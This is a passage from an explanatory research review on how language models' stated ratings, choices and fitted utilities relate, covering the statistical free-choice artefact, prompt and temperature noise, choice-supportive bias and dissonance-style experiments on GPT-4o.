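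They also tried to bring each model's choices in the dilemmas closer to its stated ranking of values by putting that ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow it. This improved the match slightly for a few models but worsened it for many others, including all the Claude models. Showing a model its own earlier choice between the same two options tests a simpler kind of consistency.

### Do the utilities act as incentives?

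If a model prefers one outcome to another, it might work harder to bring about the first. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. For each model, they first fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. Each of the 28 fits predicted more than 85 percent of the choices left out of it, and the average was 94.4 percent.

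Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without knowing which outcome the prompt had promised. There were 8,400 such comparisons.

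The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, leaving ties aside, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. To check that the method could detect better work at all, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | Text that should win if the difference matters | Share of wins (95% interval) |
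|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| With or without a plea for a strong performance | With the plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | No outcome | 59.5% (54.7–64.3) |

The plea for a strong performance improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful (last row), even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so a promised outcome can affect quality. It is therefore unlikely that the preferred outcomes failed to help because the judges were insensitive or the models ignored the prize. The interval is consistent with an average advantage for preferred outcomes of three or four percentage points at most.

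This shows that a set of fitted utilities can predict choices with 94 percent accuracy and still have no visible influence on what a model does elsewhere. The utilities could still be meaningful, because a conscientious translator would work equally well for two charities while preferring one of them, and developers train models to do each task well whatever the reward.

### Comparing choices with a model's own reports

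AI welfare researchers, who study whether AI systems have interests of their own and how to measure them, have a particular reason to combine choices with self-reports. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) argue that a single measure is easy to dismiss and that agreement between independent measures would be more convincing. They studied Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

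To collect its stated interests, each model was first asked three open questions about what it would like to discuss, 100 times each, in separate requests at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out keywords from the answers, and the most frequent ones determined each model's favourite topics. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Opus 4 was invited to talk about anything it wanted, the most frequent keywords in its answers were "liminal" and "spaces", and "consciousness" was not in the top ten. When it was asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, "consciousness" came first.

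The model then made its choices in a virtual building with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters of one kind: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or hostile criticism. After a tour with short previews of all the letters, the model had 10 or 20 minutes to move between rooms, read letters or wait. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost more than entering the others, or entering the unpleasant one earned more. At every step, the program showed the model up to 100 of its most recent actions and what it had written about each room during the tour.

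The models stated their interests in fresh contexts but made their choices in a shared one. Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between these interests and choices, stronger for some models and conditions than for others. But the steps within a session are not independent choices. A model that enters its favourite room and stays there for ten letters may have made one decision and kept to it, or the visible record may have encouraged it to stay.

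The ratings came from a separate experiment, in which the same three models and a fourth, Hermes 3, rated 42 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, using a version of a questionnaire on human wellbeing. Tagliabue and Dung sent each statement in a separate request, so the models couldn't see their other answers. They ran the questionnaire once at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 0.7, then repeated this with changes that should not have affected the answers, such as asking for a flower symbol after every word. The changes generally affected the ratings, though some patterns remained consistent.

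These ratings concern qualities such as autonomy and purpose in life, not the letters or rooms that the models chose between, so the study cannot compare the ratings of chosen and rejected options. Its questionnaire does show how to measure a model's rating noise, by repeating the same item many times in fresh contexts. Comparing that noise with choice noise would require the same temperature for both, but Tagliabue and Dung collected most of their ratings at 0.7 and their choices at 1.

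## When can the artefact appear in an AI model's ratings?

Unlike Tagliabue and Dung, Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety collected ratings and choices for the same things. Williams (2026) describes their study in detail in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers gave models transcripts of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them. In one prompt, they presented two of these "experiences" and asked which had made the model "more happy / less sad", allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In another, they presented a single experience and asked for a rating from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, the ratings and the choices correlated at 0.47 on average.

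The artefact cannot affect that correlation, because the correlation doesn't compare an earlier rating with a later one. But a researcher could turn these two prompts into a free-choice experiment just by asking for the ratings again. Whether a false spread would then appear depends on how far Chen and Risen's three assumptions hold for a language model.

### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that ratings average out at an option's true value. For a model, this can be the level around which its ratings vary, whether or not that level reflects a feeling. This matters because numerical self-reports may be poor evidence of feelings. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared such reports with probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The self-reports were not specific to any one emotional state, and they depended little on whom the question was about.

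A rating can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a model always chooses a cure for cancer over a kayak but rates both 4, because the word "cancer" lowers the first rating. If the word has the same effect at the second rating, the gap is zero both before and after the choice, so the spread is zero too. Persistent errors cannot create the artefact, and they make it smaller because the choice is then a weaker predictor of how the second rating will differ from the first.

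The second assumption is that choices depend at least partly on preferences, and the artefact requires that the same preferences guide the ratings. Models' choices clearly follow some repeatable tendency, since Zhou and Ackerman could predict most of the choices they left out of their fits. It is less certain that the same tendency guides other kinds of answer. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, free time and repetitive work, to eight models in five prompt formats. In two of the formats, the model collected points until a rising cost made it stop. The ranking of outcomes from forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the ranking from one of these formats and at −0.29 with the other, though Hung cannot completely rule out that a sign error produced the negative figure. If a model's ratings had as little to do with its choices,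 sorting the options by choice would hardly separate their ratings. The correlation of 0.47 in Ren and colleagues' study suggests a closer connection, perhaps because both of their prompts asked about happiness.

The position of an option weakens the connection further. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tested AI shopping agents, the agent took the first product listed in 56.3 percent of trials, and in about 65 percent of those where the sales cue was worth less than 3 percent of the price. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found position bias concentrated in pairs whose options were close in utility. In the 27 runs examined in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between texts, the order decided the outcome for between 8 and 84 percent of items, with a median of 40 percent. Telling the model that the options are in random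 order does not eliminate position bias, according to *GYROval* (2026).

If the experimenter randomises the order and asks once per pair, a position habit acts as choice noise. If it determined 40 percent of the choices in the normal model, regardless of the options, the false spread between equally rated options would fall from 0.67 to 0.40 points. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because position mostly determines the choice in the closest pairs, which contribute least to the spread.

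The third assumption, that ratings are imperfect, is the easiest to confirm. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5 percent of cases and correlated at 0.55. The usual benchmark for established human questionnaires is 0.70 to 0.90, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). The 0.55 correlation was calculated across models on the same item, not across one model's ratings of many options. If it also held for one model's ratings, the rating noise in the normal model would have a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 1, and the false spread would be 1.21 points.

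All three assumptions can therefore hold for a language model, but the size of the artefact depends on why its ratings and choices disagree. Suppose a model's ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.47 with the preferences behind its choices. Suppose also that choice noise is half as large as the variation in those preferences, as in the normal model. If all of the mismatch between ratings and preferences comes from fresh rating noise, equally rated options will move apart by 0.61 points. If most of it comes from persistent errors, and only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings is fresh noise, they will move apart by 0.04 points. Researchers can distinguish these cases by repeating the ratings, but not by correlating ratings with choices.

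### Fresh or shared context

The table assumes that a researcher collects ratings before and after the choice and picks pairs whose first ratings are close. The rows show whether the model can see its choice when it gives the second rating.

| Second rating given in | Options sorted by the model's own choice | Options not sorted by the model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Artefact only | Neither |
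| Shared context | Artefact and choice effect, mixed | Choice effect only |

If the model gives its second rating in a fresh context, its earlier choice cannot affect that rating. But if the researcher sorts the options by choice, the chosen ones will still tend to receive higher second ratings. If she labels them by tossing a coin instead, the average spread is zero. If she sorts them by first rating, the gap between the higher-rated option and the other one may shrink through regression to the mean, which is neither the artefact nor an effect of choosing.

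When the model chooses and rates in the same context, the choice can affect the ratings, and sorting by the model's own choice mixes this effect with the artefact. To isolate the choice's effect, the researcher needs labels unrelated to the model's preferences, such as those from an assigned choice. If she ignores the choice, its effect may cancel out, because the first-listed option's rating rises when the model chooses that option and falls when the model rejects it.

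Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give an example of the mixed case in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. They ran Brehm's experiment on simulated people played by Google's Gemma 2 model. Each character rated three products from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home and rated all three again, with its earlier actions in memory. The first ratings of the two products differed by at most one point in the "hard" condition and by at least three in the "easy" condition. The simplest characters, which had no psychological theory built in, raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.20 points after hard choices and 0.02 after easy ones. Characters built to follow dissonance theory, self-perception theory or a related theory raised it by 1.18 to 1.55 points after hard choices.

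Fixed preferences also produce larger rating changes after hard choices. In the normal model, if two equally rated options are of average appeal, the artefact raises the chosen one by half the spread, or about a third of a point. The simplest characters' rise of 0.20 (standard error 0.14) is compatible with that and with no effect. The larger rises are harder to explain this way. If the options' true values have a standard deviation of 2, the artefact can raise an option chosen from such a pair by at most 1.13 points, however noisy the ratings and choices are.

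Even so, these larger rises are weak evidence of what a model does by default. Matyas and colleagues adjusted the theory-driven characters until the characters reproduced known results, and told the dissonance-based one that people usually rationalise what they have done. In the hard condition, they also added a sentence describing the character as deliberating over the "dilemma". They compare the rise in the chosen product's rating with a figure of 0.86 for Brehm's students, but that figure matches Brehm's spread for close pairs, in which the chosen article's own rating rose by only 0.20.

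A shared context can also make the artefact smaller. If the model can see its first ratings when it rates the options again, it may copy them, errors included. Exact copying gives a spread of zero. The earlier ratings may also influence the choice. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compared choices made with the model's own ratings in view and choices made without them. When the ratings were not in view, a formula based on them described the choices less well than a simpler baseline, for both models and in both studies. When ratings and choices influence each other, their errors are no longer independent, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi's proof that equally rated options move apart no longer applies.

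### Why the artefact cannot enter fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to choices alone, so there is no first gap to hold near zero and no second gap to compare with it. The artefact is an error in measuring change, and these utilities don't measure change. They can still be wrong for other reasons, such as an unusual prompt or the model's habit of favouring an option because of its position, but there is no free-choice artefact to correct.

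Their procedure does resemble a free-choice experiment in one way, because most of the later questions compare options with similar fitted utilities. Suppose a horse and a kayak start with equal fitted utilities, and the model then picks the horse in 14 of 20 answers. The next fit will give the horse a higher utility. This change is intended, because the new answers improve an estimate that was based on too little evidence. The final fit uses all the choices together, without dividing them into those made before and after a change.

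The artefact would return if someone compared the two fits and reported that the model had come to value the horse more. The first fit would then serve as the first rating, and the new choices would both sort the options and change their utilities. Replacing ratings with another measure does not remove the artefact. Izuma and Murayama point out that it also affects studies that use brain activity to measure people's preferences. For a model, the equivalent measure would be a probe. Ren and colleagues trained probes that predicted a model's choices with 82.9 percent accuracy, nearly as well as the fitted utilities (84.6 percent). If a researcher selected pairs of options with close probe readings, sorted the options by whether the model chose them, and took new readings with a different prompt, the readings could move apart just as ratings do.

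### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same rating when the researcher repeats the same rating prompt in a fresh context, so the spread is about zero whichever option the model chose.

Models do not always repeat their outputs exactly, even at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that when identical prompts were sent repeatedly at this setting, the number of different outputs was 24 percent of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A one-digit rating can vary less than a longer text, so the spread should still be small.

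A rating that repeats exactly can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied models that score essays. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeated scores, but the models' average severity hardly changed at temperature 0. Each model was consistently too harsh or too lenient. The rating scale also hides differences. If a model rates 500 events from 1 to 7, at least 17,608 of the 124,750 pairs must tie, and the same pairs tie again at temperature 0, even if the model would reliably prefer one event in every pair.

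Now suppose the researcher rewords the second rating prompt. Each wording may raise the ratings of some options and lower those of others, for reasons unrelated to the model's general tendency. This wording error stays the same when a prompt is repeated but changes when the prompt is reworded. The analyst then cannot distinguish it from rating noise, and the artefact returns. If the wording errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, and the choice noise is the same as before, the false spread between equally rated options is again 0.67 points, even though no answer involved random sampling.

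*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes consistency between runs of the same prompt from consistency between prompts that mean the same but use different words. Temperature 0 improves only the first. In the drift study, altering the input slightly raised the share of different outputs from 24 to 57 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 9 to 27 percent for Llama. In a shared context, the second prompt necessarily differs from the first because it contains the choice. The added text could change the ratings haphazardly, without favouring the chosen option, and the analyst would still find a positive spread after sorting.

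Hung's results give a rough idea of how much the prompt matters. He could fully analyse only five of his eight models, because the others, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. When his figures for those five are added up, about 21 percent of the variation in one model's scores for different outcomes was common to all the formats, 48 percent was specific to one format, and 31 percent changed from one repetition to the next.

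If ratings and choices behaved like his formats, repeating the same rating prompt would produce a false spread of 0.07 standard deviations of the ratings. Using a different format for the second rating would raise it to 0.19. If all the variation between repetitions disappeared at temperature 0, the spread would be zero with the same prompt and 0.25 with a different format. The spread with a different format would increase because removing the randomness also makes the choice a clearer sign of the common tendency. Rewording a question is usually a smaller change than switching formats, so its effect would probably lie between those of repeating the prompt and changing the format.

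### What averaging does to the false spread

Models can answer the same question hundreds of times, which makes averaging an obvious remedy for noise. Whether it reduces the artefact depends on which answers the researcher averages. For pairs with equal first ratings, D is 0 and the earlier formula simplifies to

expected spread = 2vφ(0)/√(v + c²) ≈ 0.80v/√(v + c²), where v = t²s²/(t² + s²).

As before, t², s² and c² are the variances of the true gap, the rating noise and the choice noise. In the normal model, t² is 8.

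| First ratings | Choices | s² | c² | False spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per option | One per pair | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Average of ten | One per pair | 0.2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| One per option | Majority of very many | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Average of ten | Majority of very many | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| One per option | One very noisy pick per pair | 2 | 32 | 0.22 |

Averaging ten first ratings reduces v from 1.6 to about 0.2. Options with equal average ratings are then close in value, so the choice between them adds little information and the artefact shrinks. Averaging many choices makes the artefact larger, because an option the model picks most of the time is almost certainly the one it favours, and the second ratings will reflect the difference that the first ratings missed.

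Reducing the noise in a model's choices can therefore make the artefact worse. Suppose a researcher copies Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, asking about each pair 20 times and taking the majority answer, but has the model rate each event only once before the choices and once after. The false spread will be about 0.96 points, compared with 0.67 if she asked about each pair once. Even with ten first ratings per event, making the choices nearly free of noise more than triples the false spread, from 0.11 to 0.35. Averaging several second ratings makes the estimate more precise but does not change the expected spread.

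The last row of the table represents a forced pick between near-equals, where position or chance has a large influence. The choice noise for each option has a standard deviation of 4, twice that of the true values. Most of the artefact disappears because the choice contains little information. For the same reason, a small spread is not a sign of accurate ratings.

The gain from averaging first ratings also depends on varying the prompt. Suppose sampling and wording each contribute half the variance of the rating noise. If the researcher averages ten answers to one prompt and uses a different wording for the second rating, the false spread is 0.45 points rather than 0.11, because all ten answers share one wording error. If she uses the same wording both times, the wording error is persistent and the false spread falls to 0.04.

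Hung's calculations also suggest this. He estimates how well a model's preference profile would hold up with a new set of prompts and repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five formats and five repetitions, the estimate is 0.348. Doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516.

### Two false conclusions

Suppose a researcher has an AI model rate several hundred events, each in a fresh context. She picks 100 pairs with equal ratings, asks the model to choose once from each pair and then has it rate the events again, also in fresh contexts. If the AI model's answers have the same noise as in the normal model, the chosen events gain an average of 0.67 points on the rejected ones, and the second ratings favour the chosen event in about 65 of the 100 pairs.

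The model gave its second ratings without any record of its choices, so the 0.67 is not evidence that it "commits to" its values, in the sense of valuing something more once it has chosen it. She would have expected the same 0.67 if she had collected both sets of ratings first and the choices last.

Comparing models could make this mistake more convincing. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models choose more decisively. If a small model's choice noise has a standard deviation of 2 and a large model's 0.5, with equal rating noise, their false spreads will be 0.41 and 0.88. The researcher might report that models become more committed to their values as they grow, when the large model is only choosing more consistently. (If the large model also rated more consistently, the difference could shrink or reverse.)

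The first ratings showed no agreement with the choice only because she had selected pairs with equal ratings. If she had drawn pairs at random, both the first and the second ratings would have agreed with the choice about 80 percent of the time. The second ratings agree with it in 65 percent of pairs, which is a partial return to that level. She would also be mistaken, then, to conclude that the model's ratings had come into line with its choices and so confirm them.

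This second conclusion is partly sound. The second ratings could not agree with the choices more often than chance unless something guided both, so the agreement is evidence of a common tendency. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues draw a similar inference from a different experiment. They trained inputs to win forced choices, found that these inputs also raised the models' self-reports, and took this as evidence of "a shared underlying construct". Their inference does not depend on a before-and-after comparison of tied pairs, so the artefact does not affect it. The error in the second conclusion is treating the agreement as something that developed after the choice.

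### Rating only after the choice

A researcher could avoid the artefact by leaving out the first ratings. If the model chooses between two randomly drawn events and then rates both, there is no gap between earlier ratings to distort. But if the choice and the ratings share a context, she cannot tell how much of the difference in ratings was there before the choice.

In the normal model, chosen options are worth about 2.02 points more than rejected ones on average, because people and models tend to choose what they prefer. If choosing added another 0.30 points, the ratings would differ by 2.32. The researcher would see only this total, and she would see the same total if choosing had no effect and the values and choice noise were all about 15 percent larger. More data would make her estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't separate its parts.

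If the model gives its ratings in a fresh context, the choice cannot affect them, so the whole difference reflects the tendency that guides both answers. But such a study does not test whether choosing would change the ratings if the model could see its choice.

### What if a model has no preferences?

The artefact requires a "preference" only in the sense of a repeatable tendency that influences the ratings and the choices in the same direction. It can therefore apply to language models even if they have no stable preferences in a stronger sense. Chawla and colleagues use the word in a similarly limited way, to mean that a model's behaviour looks as if it came from an ordering of the options, whatever the mechanism is.

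The tendency could be a liking for certain words, an imitation of what people usually say, or even a factual belief. Suppose a model rates the populations of cities from 1 to 10, says which of two equally rated cities is larger, and then rates them again. If its estimates are noisy, the city it picked will tend to get the higher second rating, although no preference is involved. Williams argues that current experiments do not adequately distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states in a model from preferences, value judgements or role-play, and the artefact can arise with any of these.

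If the objection means that a model's answers have no common tendency at all, the artefact disappears, as it does when choices are purely random. A reliable positive spread in fresh contexts would therefore be evidence against this version of the objection, but not evidence that choosing had changed anything.

A model may switch between several rankings. If it draws a new ranking at random for every fresh context, the average of the rankings acts as the common tendency, and the switching adds noise to both ratings and choices. In a shared context, however, the model may keep the same ranking for the whole conversation. Suppose it gives its first ratings in one conversation, then takes on a cautious character in another, where it both chooses and gives its second ratings. The second ratings will match the choices better than the first ones did, because the same character produced both. The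 ratings of the chosen and rejected options can then move apart even if the researcher fixed the pairs in advance and the model would have given the same second ratings without choosing.

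## Does making a choice really change a language model's later ratings?

When a choice stays in the conversation, it changes the later answers of several language models. The evidence is stronger for factual questions than for preferences. None of the experiments below randomly assigned a model a choice between two things it values and then had it rate both.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

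In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, would stick to its first answer more often when it could see that answer. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. In half the trials Gemma could still see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. The second prompt also mentioned a fictitious second model, whose advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was missing. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each condition, at temperature 1.

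Gemma changed 32.5 percent of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Most changes followed opposing advice, after which Gemma changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. The trials without advice give a cleaner comparison. Gemma never changed a visible answer in those trials, even when its confidence had been low, but it changed roughly 12 percent of hidden ones (estimated from the other figures).

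Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. An ideal reasoner who receives no advice would stay equally confident in its first answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its final confidence in that answer was within 0.001 of this ideal on average. Seeing the answer raised its confidence to 0.210 above the ideal.

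This design avoids the free-choice artefact because both conditions follow the option that Gemma first chose, so anything that choice revealed about the model's knowledge would affect both equally. The hidden condition also shows that the artefact was close to zero here. The artefact arises only when a choice reveals something that the first rating missed, but Gemma's choice was a random draw from probabilities that the researchers had already measured.

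They ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect. The first tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it saw. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and in some trials the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these planted answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its own, so it was still responding to the question. The false adviser had also supported some of the planted answers that Gemma kept.

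In the second, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2 percent) than hidden ones (33.2 percent). With all the information in the prompt, this difference should have disappeared if Gemma kept visible answers only because text in the prompt influenced it more than knowledge stored in its weights.

In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Seeing that answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed 31.3 percent of hidden answers and 33.2 percent of visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

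This is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Gemma's earlier reply came from the same weights and the same question, so it isn't independent evidence for the answer, yet Gemma's confidence rose about as much as if it were. By Bayes' rule, agreement from an independent source that is right 80 percent of the time should raise confidence from 70 to 90 percent, which is about the increase that Kumaran and colleagues observed. Another model's answer would be closer to independent evidence, but it had no detectable effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive towards consistency with itself.

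GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. But all of these questions had a correct answer. Becoming surer of a city's latitude does not mean valuing anything more, so the results do not show that choosing a holiday or a charity would raise the model's rating of it.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar effect for a choice with no correct answer. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When the conversation contained no record of a choice, the model's later answers varied across all ten. When they let the model draw an option at random and added the result to the conversation, its later answers matched the drawn option about 99 percent of the time.

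The artefact cannot explain this either. Every copy of the conversation was identical until the draw, so the option drawn could not reflect a preference that one copy had and another lacked. But the model only had to stay with the number it had picked, which it could do without rating that option any higher.

### Describing the chosen candidate

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring ratings. In its main experiment, a model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second model received both descriptions and the decision, then interpreted each candidate's neutral traits. GPT-4o scored the interpretations from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

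Zhuang and colleagues tested 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, running the experiment 50 times with each. Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably on average. Most interpreted the chosen candidate's traits favourably or close to neutrally. The researchers also gave the task to 284 people who had a degree or were studying for one. They made their own choices, and their average scores were 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one.

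There were no ratings before the choice, so this experiment cannot produce the artefact in its usual form. But the models and people made the choices themselves, and nobody interpreted the traits without knowing of a decision, so part of the gap may have existed before the choice. Assigning the traits at random does not rule this out, because the choosers saw the neutral traits too. Someone who believes that results matter more than process will tend to choose a candidate who cares about results, and will later describe that trait favourably. One participant used this belief to defend a trait of his chosen option.

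Existing opinions of the neutral traits probably do not explain the whole gap. If two values are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the higher exceeds the lower by 1.13 standard deviations on average. To produce the human gap of 4.28 points, opinions of the neutral traits would need a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, and those traits alone would have to decide every choice. That seems implausible for traits that the researchers selected as neutral. However, the chosen candidate may also have had more impressive good traits, which could make the neutral ones look better, and this calculation does not limit how large that effect could be.

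A small change of wording provides better evidence. When the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen", the average scores were 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. When it said "was chosen by you", they were 3.50 and −2.3. The gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Opinions formed before the choice should contribute equally to both versions, so the extra 1.9 points most likely come from giving the model credit for the decision. (The study labels the accompanying measures of variation as standard errors, but its test results make more sense if they are standard deviations. In that case the increase is well beyond chance.)

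Zhuang and colleagues also tested 17 models on memory. Each model chose between options in five pairs, then matched features to options. Most models matched positive features correctly more often when they belonged to the chosen option. The original descriptions were still in the conversation, so the models' mistakes were in using available text. Larger models in the same family usually made fewer mistakes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. This experiment also sorts the options by the model's own choice, so the bias could appear even if choosing has no effect. A model may make more use of the features that led to its choice, and so match them more accurately.

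### Training the difference away

In December 2025, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*. They trained four models further on 2,500 artificial examples. In 2,000 of these, the model had to evaluate the same features whether they belonged to a chosen or a rejected option. In the other 500, it practised relying on the stated facts. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new features.

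| Model | Chosen, before training | Rejected, before training | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 | 0.28 |

The gap in the interpretations fell by 94.3 percent on average, and the bias in the memory task by 81.5 percent. Scores on a separate test of social bias hardly changed. Asking a model to reason step by step, without further training, reduced the gap in the interpretations by 88.2 percent but made the memory bias worse on average, because Qwen3's small initial bias grew to about six times its original size. The memory bias fell in the other three models.

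The training does not show that choosing caused the original gap. It taught the models to classify features as positive, negative or neutral and to evaluate them accordingly. A model that has learned to call neutral traits neutral will rate both candidates near zero, whether its earlier ratings reflected the choice or an opinion it already had. In the memory test, too, training removed GPT-4o mini's bias without making it more accurate. Before training, the model correctly assigned 66 percent of the chosen options' positive features and 34 percent of the rejected options'. Afterwards the figures were 47 and 53 percent, so the average stayed at 50 percent.

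The tendency also varies in strength among recent models. Qwen3's initial gap was small, and DeepSeek-R1, from the same year, had a gap more than eleven times as large.

### GPT-4o and the essays on Putin

An essay experiment can avoid sorting by choice because the researcher decides which side each participant will argue for. The groups should then have the same attitudes at the start, so a later difference must come from the instructions or the writing. With people, self-selection can return if some refuse to write. Those who refuse to praise a politician are probably the ones who dislike him most, so the remaining group looks more favourable to him.

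For *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Banaji and colleagues ran such an experiment on GPT-4o in October and November 2024. In the second of two studies, they asked it for essays of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin was a good leader, arguing that he was a bad one, or explaining the normal distribution. In half the prompts for essays on Putin, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that they already had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the rest, they told it which side to argue. They then told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and use its general knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

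The table shows the average ratings from 150 conversations in each condition. The unit is the standard deviation of all the ratings, and zero is the overall average.

| Essay | No choice | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Putin as a good leader | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| The normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Putin as a bad leader | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay even when it had no choice. The gap between the two Putin conditions was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so offering a choice made the gap about a third larger.

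*Kernels of Selfhood* describes these effects as enormous by human standards. Cohen's d for the difference between the two Putin conditions was 3.2 without a choice and 4.2 with one. But Cohen's d divides the difference by the variation in ratings, which here comes from repeated conversations with one model rather than from many different people, as in a human experiment. A large d may mean only that GPT-4o gives similar answers each time.

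The design largely avoids self-selection because the researchers steered GPT-4o towards the essay they wanted, so its choice was nominal and resembled an assigned one. They also ran one conversation from each condition in every batch, on the same account and day, because GPT-4o's ratings seemed to vary between accounts and days.

In the rare cases when GPT-4o would not write an essay, the researchers discarded the conversation and started another, which could have slightly biased the results. But even if it refused 2 percent of the requests for praise, always in the conversations where it would have rated Putin lowest, discarding them would raise the group's average by only about 0.02 in the table's units. The difference between the two groups that praised him was about 0.4.

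A more serious concern is that the prompts differed in tone as well as in choice. The prompt that gave GPT-4o no choice included the words "I insist" and "must", while the other was polite and explained what the researchers needed. The same change of wording seemed to raise ratings of Putin slightly after essays on the normal distribution, although that difference could be due to chance. That rise cannot explain why choice strengthened the effect in both directions, but a forceful order might weaken the influence of any essay.

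Lehr and colleagues did rule out one explanation based on the wording, that having a choice led GPT-4o to write more persuasive essays. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality and how favourably they portrayed Putin, and controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

### Is it just the context window?

Lehr and colleagues had considered whether GPT-4o might write favourable text simply because there was already favourable text in its context window, the text it works from. They accepted that this could explain the shift that occurred without a choice, but argued that it would not make the shift depend on whether GPT-4o had chosen the essay.

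Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that this contrast makes no sense, because every effect of a conversation on a model works through the context window, including any effect of the words "freely choose". They added that small changes in format or wording can alter a model's output in surprising ways, and they saw no evidence that this effect was different.

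They also repeated the first study three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay or the user's message included it. One version used the chat website, another used the programming interface, and the third put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels showing who had written each part. In all three, ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position, regardless of who had written it.

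These results show that the basic shift does not depend on the model having written the essay. They do not explain the additional shift when GPT-4o had a choice, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate the objection's factual claim. They also reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human, because they had called its behaviour mimicry and said it was not evidence of sentience.

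Cummins and colleagues are right that a context-window effect can also be a humanlike pattern. But that label does not explain why one sentence has more influence than another. If GPT-4o responds to the idea of having chosen, the effect should persist across many wordings of that idea, whereas an effect of particular words should appear with some wordings and not others. *Kernels of Selfhood* used only one wording for each condition, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

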